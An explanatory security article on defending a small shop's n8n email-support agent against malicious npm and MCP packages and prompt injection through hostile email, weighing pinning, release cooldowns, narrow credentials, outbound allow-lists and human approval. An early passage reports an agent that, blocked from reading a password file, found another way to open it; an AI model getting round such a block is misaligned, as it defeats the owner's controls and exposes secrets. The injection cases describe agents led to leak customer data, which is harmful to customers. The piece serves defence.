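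But a model is easier to attack on a large scale than an employee. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the workflow, then send wording that works on a popular model to every business that uses that model. The shop's agent also handles each message with no memory of earlier ones, whereas an employee might become suspicious after the tenth strange email.

More capable models also give attackers some new openings. In one attack on Antigravity, the tool blocked the model from reading a file of passwords directly, and the model found another way to open it. Rehberger's attack likewise depended on an agent that kept looking for ways around each obstacle, since a less resourceful model would have stopped when the page failed to load.

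On the evidence so far, better models have made injection much less likely to succeed, but they haven't solved the problem. The absence of successful attacks in some of Anthropic's tests is impressive, but those tests covered only the attacks someone had thought to include, as Rehberger's attack shows. A leading model is worth choosing for the shop, particularly over one that fails half the time, but it still needs tools that limit what a malicious email can do if the injection succeeds.

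SQL injection took more than a decade to become rare, even though programmers had a complete fix. David C recalls that attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases, and fell only once better defaults spread. Low-code platforms can set such defaults for agents. A reply tool could, for instance, reply only to the person who wrote in unless the owner deliberately allowed other recipients.

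## Limits a workflow owner can set

A workflow owner can decide which nodes n8n loads, when they change, what each credential can access, and which actions need a person's approval. The owner can't inspect every release on npm or make a language model immune to hostile email. No single limit covers every failure. Pinning a node's version keeps out a hijacked release, for example, but has no effect on an email with hidden instructions.

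### Choosing which nodes n8n may load

The surest protection against a malicious community node is not to install it. If the courier publishes API documentation, n8n's built-in HTTP Request node can send the same parcel query without running community-written code alongside the encryption key. A copy of n8n's changelog on the Yarn package manager's website also lists an option to restrict the use of credentials in that node, which could help prevent the courier key from being sent to another service.

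Owners who want community nodes can control them with environment variables. n8n's *Nodes* gives these names and defaults:

| Setting | Listed default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| `N8N_COMMUNITY_PACKAGES_ENABLED` | `true` | Turns off all community nodes, including verified ones |
| `N8N_UNVERIFIED_PACKAGES_ENABLED` | `true` | Blocks unverified nodes |
| `N8N_VERIFIED_PACKAGES_ENABLED` | `true` | Hides verified nodes from the panel |
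| `N8N_COMMUNITY_PACKAGES_MANAGED_BY_ENV` | `false` | Limits the instance to a written list of packages |

The default for unverified nodes conflicts with n8n's notes on version 3.0, which describe them as turned off. An owner who wants them off should set the value to `false` explicitly. On n8n Cloud, the instance owner can turn off verified community nodes in the console.

n8n used to have a separate setting for agents. In the 2025 forum thread *MCP Community node not working as Agent tool*, a respondent told users to set `N8N_COMMUNITY_PACKAGES_ALLOW_TOOL_USAGE` to `true` so that an agent could call a community node. n8n's current list omits this setting, so owners shouldn't rely on it. It controlled only whether a model could use the node as a tool, and a malicious node's code doesn't need a model's permission to read files.

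The written list is the most useful of these controls for the shop. n8n's *Environment variable installation* explains that, from version 2.21, n8n compares the installed packages with the list each time it starts. It installs missing packages, corrects versions and uninstalls any package not on the list. The settings page becomes read-only, so a colleague can't add or update a node there.

The list can also include a checksum for each package. If unverified packages are switched off, n8n will not start when the list contains an unverified package without a checksum. According to n8n, pinning a checksum resolves this, which would let the shop keep its courier node without allowing other unverified packages. The checksum shows only that the package is the one the owner chose, so n8n will still install a malicious package if the owner chose it.

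### Pinning and private mirrors

An entry in the list pins a package only if it includes an exact version. If the owner omits the version for a package n8n hasn't vetted, n8n installs whatever version npm supplies and doesn't correct it at later restarts.

Pinning version 1.0.15 would have protected existing users of `postmark-mcp`, and pinning did protect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image. The owner also has to pin the packages that an MCP server uses, because harmful code can arrive through them. FutureSearch, for example, received the harmful LiteLLM through a plugin. The owner cannot pin a remote MCP server.

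Pinning a package also blocks security fixes. Vishal Agarwal, chief technology officer of Averlo, told ReversingLabs that "'Patch fast and pin tight' are in structural conflict", and that the right choice depends on what a package can reach. By that reasoning, the shop should update n8n itself most quickly, because it receives email from strangers and holds every credential. A courier node that makes one kind of request will seldom need an urgent fix.

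A company with many workflows can run a private mirror, a registry that holds copies of approved packages. n8n can install from one, though the setting requires a licence. *Your upstream is not your friend*, from Cloudsmith, which sells such registries, recommends holding new packages there and rechecking them as reports come in, because a package that passes at first may turn out to be malicious days later.

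Mirrors can also preserve malware. Socket describes a malicious package for the Go programming language whose author later replaced the malicious code in the public repository with harmless code. Go's official mirror had already saved the harmful version and went on serving it for three years. So someone also has to remove bad packages from a private mirror, and that work is hard to justify for a shop with one community node.

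### How much a seven-day wait helps

A dependency cooldown is a deliberate delay between the publication of a new version and its installation, during which security companies are expected to find most harmful releases. William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued for cooldowns in November 2025. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week.

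If a harmful version stays available for *T* days and the owner waits *w* days after a version's release before installing it, the owner can install the harmful version only during its last *T* − *w* days, and never if *T* is less than *w*. Suppose an owner installs or updates a package at a random moment in the 30 days after the harmful version appears. The chance of getting that version is *T*/30 without a wait and (*T* − 7)/30 with a seven-day wait, or zero if *T* is less than 7. If the version stays available for longer than 30 days, *T* counts as 30.

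| Harmful version | Time available | Chance with no wait | Chance with a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | 0.09% | 0 |
| `agent-framework`, both releases | At most 55 minutes | 0.13% | 0 |
| Zapier's core packages | At most 7¼ hours | 1.0% | 0 |
| MALFEX: `native-runner` | About 2 days | 7% | 0 |
| MALFEX: `imgbundle` | 7 days 20 hours | 26% | 3% |
| `postmark-mcp` | About 8 days | 27% | 3% |
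| MALFEX: `cdn-img-fetch` | About 12 days | 40% | 17% |
| MALFEX: `function-flag`, latest version | At least 429 days | 100% | 77% |

The `agent-framework` figure runs from the first upload to about 21:30 UTC, by which time Read found both versions gone. StepSecurity's quarantine times give a shorter total of 39 minutes. The Zapier figure runs from Aikido's first detection of the worm to Zapier's removal of the packages, so the true time was probably shorter. The dates for the MALFEX packages come from two articles by The Hacker News.

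A seven-day wait would have avoided the Zapier, LiteLLM and `agent-framework` releases. It would have been about a day too short for `postmark-mcp`, but two weeks would have been enough. The MALFEX campaign lasted for years, but npm removed some of its packages within days. No practical wait would have kept out `function-flag`, whose latest version dates from August 2025 and was still on npm in October 2026. ITPro's *Hackers are using these malicious npm packages to target developers* describes ten other packages that stayed up for more than four months.

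Waiting therefore protects much better against hijacked releases of popular packages than against obscure packages that were malicious from the start. Woodruff's figure of eight out of ten may overstate the benefit for n8n users, because researchers tend to study well-known attacks and security companies watch popular packages most closely.

More frequent updates also raise the risk. Someone who updated LiteLLM by hand once a month had about a 0.1% chance of updating during the 40 minutes. A machine that fetched the newest version once a day, at a random time, had about a 3% chance, and one that did so every hour had about a 67% chance. n8n updates a community node only when someone asks, so the shop gains more from applying the wait to MCP servers and other programs that fetch packages automatically.

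npm added a minimum release age setting in February 2026, and Willison (2026) lists similar settings in six other package tools, including Python's pip. n8n's list of node settings has no equivalent, so the shop's owner would have to look up the publication date on npm and enter a version that is at least a week old.

### Two objections to waiting

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a cooldown delays an urgent fix from a trusted maintainer just as it delays an attacker's release. Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security products, accepts a short wait as a fallback but not as the basis of a security programme.

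An automatic seven-day delay on updates also holds back security fixes, but an owner can make exceptions. If the project has published an advisory about a serious flaw that affects the owner's workflow, seven more days of exposure to a known attack is probably a greater risk than installing the new release immediately. Routine releases can still wait, since several package tools let users exempt only particular packages from the delay. The owner should confirm the advisory somewhere other than the project's own pages, because an attacker who controls a maintainer's accounts can also publish advisories.

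The other objection to waiting is that someone has to install a release before anyone discovers that it is harmful, so waiting works only while other people are less careful. This is partly true. FutureSearch discovered the harmful LiteLLM release because it crashed one of the company's machines, and AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research* says that registries often remove malicious packages only after developers have downloaded them.

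But automated scanners would still examine new releases if every user waited a week, because scanning doesn't depend on anyone installing the package first. Amazon's programme continuously checks packages on npm and PyPI, and Koi's scanner flagged the change in `postmark-mcp`. A more serious problem is that attackers could publish code that stays harmless for eight days, and they would have reason to do so if users generally waited a week. `mailreader` already takes its instructions from a page that its operator can change at any time, including after the wait.

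### Giving the workflow less to lose

Separate accounts limit the loss from an attack, whether it comes from a malicious node or a hostile email, but they don't prevent it. Instead of sharing the website's database login, n8n could use a new read-only login limited to a few columns of open orders. If the shop has 20,000 past customers and 300 open orders, a thief with the new login gets 300 records instead of 20,000.

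The support mailbox should be a separate account that the owner doesn't use to reset passwords for other accounts. A new mailbox also has no old mail to expose. The model provider's API key should have a spending limit. The courier may offer a key that can track parcels but not book deliveries.

The 2025 entry on *Excessive Agency* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, describes an assistant that only needs to summarise a user's mail but has a tool that can also send messages. OWASP recommends a tool that can only read mail, a read-only OAuth scope, or a person who reviews and sends each draft.

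The OAuth scope is the strongest of these limits for the shop because Google enforces it. If the shop only makes the model's tool read-only, n8n's credential store still holds a broader token, which a malicious node could copy. A narrow scope limits what both the model and anyone who steals the token can do.

If the shop can't replace its courier node, it can run the node in a second n8n instance with its own container, database and encryption key. The main workflow would send that instance a parcel number and receive a status. A malicious node could then read the courier key and the parcel numbers, but not the mailbox or the customer database. It could still put hostile text in the status.

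### Restricting outbound connections

An outbound allow-list is a firewall rule that lets the shop's machine contact only Google, the model provider and the courier. The owner has to enforce it outside n8n, because a community node can open its own connections without using n8n's settings.

The theft through `agent-framework` shows how well this can work. Read found that the malware sent everything in a single request to the testing service webhook.site, with no second address and no retry after a failure. A machine that couldn't reach webhook.site would have lost nothing by that route. In September 2025, after the first wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had advised organisations to block that site, pin packages and replace developers' credentials.

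Blocking known bad addresses works only until an attacker chooses a new one. The LiteLLM attacker used `models.litellm.cloud`, which someone reading a log could easily mistake for LiteLLM's own address. An allow-list would have blocked this address because the workflow owner would not have added it.

The method is much weaker when a permitted service can carry data out. The shop's firewall must let n8n contact Gmail, and Gmail delivers to anyone. An injected model can put another customer's address in a reply, which passes through the firewall as part of an ordinary encrypted connection to Google. `postmark-mcp` likewise sent its hidden copies through Postmark, the service its users had installed it to reach.

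A malicious node could also use the attacker's own Google account. Most firewalls can check that a connection goes to Google but not whose account it uses. GitHub has the same weakness, and a company whose developers need GitHub can't block it. The November worm posted stolen secrets there, and the MALFEX package `imgdecode` fetched its harmful code from there.

For email, the owner needs to limit what the workflow can do within the permitted service, such as by fixing the recipient and confining searches to the sender's own orders. These limits protect against injected text because the model can't change a fixed field, but they don't stop a malicious node that has copied the Gmail token and sends its own mail.

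### Approval and approval fatigue

n8n can pause a workflow until a person approves the next step. The shop could require this before the agent sends a reply, deletes a message or changes an order. Deletion deserves approval even in a workflow that sends replies automatically, because the shop may not be able to undo it.

Approval works mainly against injected text. Malicious code inside a node can send a stolen key without going through n8n's approval step. Approval also would not have exposed the change in `postmark-mcp`, because the server added the hidden address after the agent had supplied a normal recipient.

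An approval step also depends on the reviewer paying attention. If the shop receives 60 emails a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, reviewing takes half an hour a day. If one hostile email arrives in a month, the reviewer sees about 1,800 replies and should reject one for security reasons. After several hundred harmless replies, most people will start to approve without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. This can leave the shop worse off than having no approval step if the owner has loosened other limits because a person is supposedly checking.

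The shop can reduce the number of approval requests by automatically sending routine replies that go to the original sender, use fixed wording and contain only that sender's parcel status. A person would review the rest, such as refunds and replies the model has written freely. If those make up a tenth of the mail, the reviewer has six decisions a day and can reasonably spend two minutes on each.

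The approval request should show the reviewer the original email, the exact recipient and the complete reply, and n8n should take these from the workflow's data. If the model writes a summary for the reviewer, a successful injection can make it falsely reassuring. Staff should view the text without loading external images.

### Logs and replacing credentials

Logs help the owner find out what happened after a theft, though they rarely stop one. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed its package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on 24 March to check their systems, although it says the harmful versions were available for 40 minutes. To follow that advice, an owner needed a record of what the machine had installed and when.

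A malicious node has the same access as n8n and can change n8n's own logs, so the owner should also use records kept by other companies, such as Google's sign-in history and the Sent folder. Firewall logs would show attempts to contact unfamiliar addresses. Saved workflow runs would show failed tool calls from someone testing prompt injections, but they also contain customers' messages, so the owner should delete them after a set time.

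After an attack through a package, the order of the repairs matters. If the owner enters a new Gmail token while the malicious node is still running, the node can steal that one as well. A safer order is:

1. Disconnect the machine and keep a copy of its disk and logs for investigation.
2. Build a clean machine without the harmful package.
3. Revoke all four old credentials at the services that issued them.
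4. Create new credentials and enter them on the clean machine.
5. Check the mailbox, database and courier account for changes made with the old ones.

If the investigation will take time, the owner should revoke the credentials immediately, even though the workflow will stop. Deleting a credential from n8n isn't enough because the thief's copy still works. The owner should replace all four credentials, since one node on a self-hosted instance could have read them all. LiteLLM likewise told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised.

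Replacing credentials after a prompt injection doesn't protect against the next hostile email. The owner usually has to turn off or restrict the tool that the model misused, then find out which customers' data it sent.

### Owners without programming skills

Several of these controls require the kind of work that people choose low-code platforms to avoid. In the forum thread *How to enable community nodes as tools*, a user running n8n on Windows 11 couldn't work out how to set an environment variable. In the other thread about the same setting, a user had set the variable, confirmed its value and reinstalled, but the node still didn't work as a tool. Both users could tell that they had failed because they were trying to allow something, but an owner who fails to block something may not notice.

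Waiting periods are also easy to misconfigure. In *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, daniakash found that JavaScript tools use four names for the setting and measure it in different units. Someone who copies the number 7 from a tool that counts days to one that counts minutes gets a wait of seven minutes.

Some of the most effective limits need little technical skill. The owner can create a separate mailbox, approve fewer Gmail permissions, remove an unused node and add an approval step by clicking through ordinary settings. A hired technician could probably set up a restricted database login, a firewall rule or a package list in a few hours. If the shop can't get that help, n8n Cloud is a reasonable choice because it offers no unverified nodes and n8n maintains the machine.

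The owner can't set every control. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sort attacks on MCP systems by which of six layers, from the model's provider to the registry, can stop them earliest. They found that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in the application that runs the model, the network connection and the supply chain. The shop can choose n8n as its application and limit what n8n's agent may do, but it can't make a registry inspect code or a server's operator announce changes.

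### The shop after these changes

Suppose the owner replaces the courier node with the HTTP Request node, moves support mail to a new account, and gives n8n a database login that can read only recent orders. The workflow looks up the sender's own orders and keeps the reply's recipient fixed. It sends standard answers about parcels automatically, staff approve all other replies, and a firewall allows connections only to necessary services.

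An ordinary hostile email can now do little more than produce a wrong or embarrassing draft. No one can steal the courier key through a community node, because the workflow no longer has one. The remaining risk is mostly in software the shop can't do without. A hijacked release of n8n could still take all four credentials and send them out through Gmail, and a flaw in n8n could let an intruder do the same. Tired staff could also approve a harmful reply. In each case the attacker would find recent orders and a newer mailbox instead of the shop's whole history, but those still contain customers' names and addresses.

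| Control | Malicious package | Later change by its author | Hijacked release | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing only verified nodes | Blocks it unless review misses it | Blocks versions n8n hasn't approved | Blocks versions n8n hasn't approved | No effect |
| Exact version and checksum | No effect if the chosen version is harmful | Blocks it until the owner updates | Blocks it until the owner updates | No effect |
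| Private mirror | Helps only if someone checks the package | Holds back new versions | Holds back new versions | No effect |
| Seven-day wait | Often too short | Missed `postmark-mcp` by a day | Avoids most known cases | No effect |
| Separate accounts, narrow scopes | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Outbound allow-list | Blocks the thief's server, not Gmail | No help against `postmark-mcp` | Blocks webhook.site, not Gmail | Little help if the agent can send email |
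| Fixed recipient and sender's own orders | No effect on code that copies the token | No effect on code that copies the token | No effect on code that copies the token | Prevents most leaks by reply |
| Human approval | No effect on hidden code | No effect on hidden code | No effect on hidden code | Works if the reviewer notices |
| Logs kept elsewhere | Help afterwards | Help afterwards | Help afterwards | Help afterwards |
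| Replacing credentials | Ends stolen access | Ends stolen access | Ends stolen access | Usually no effect |
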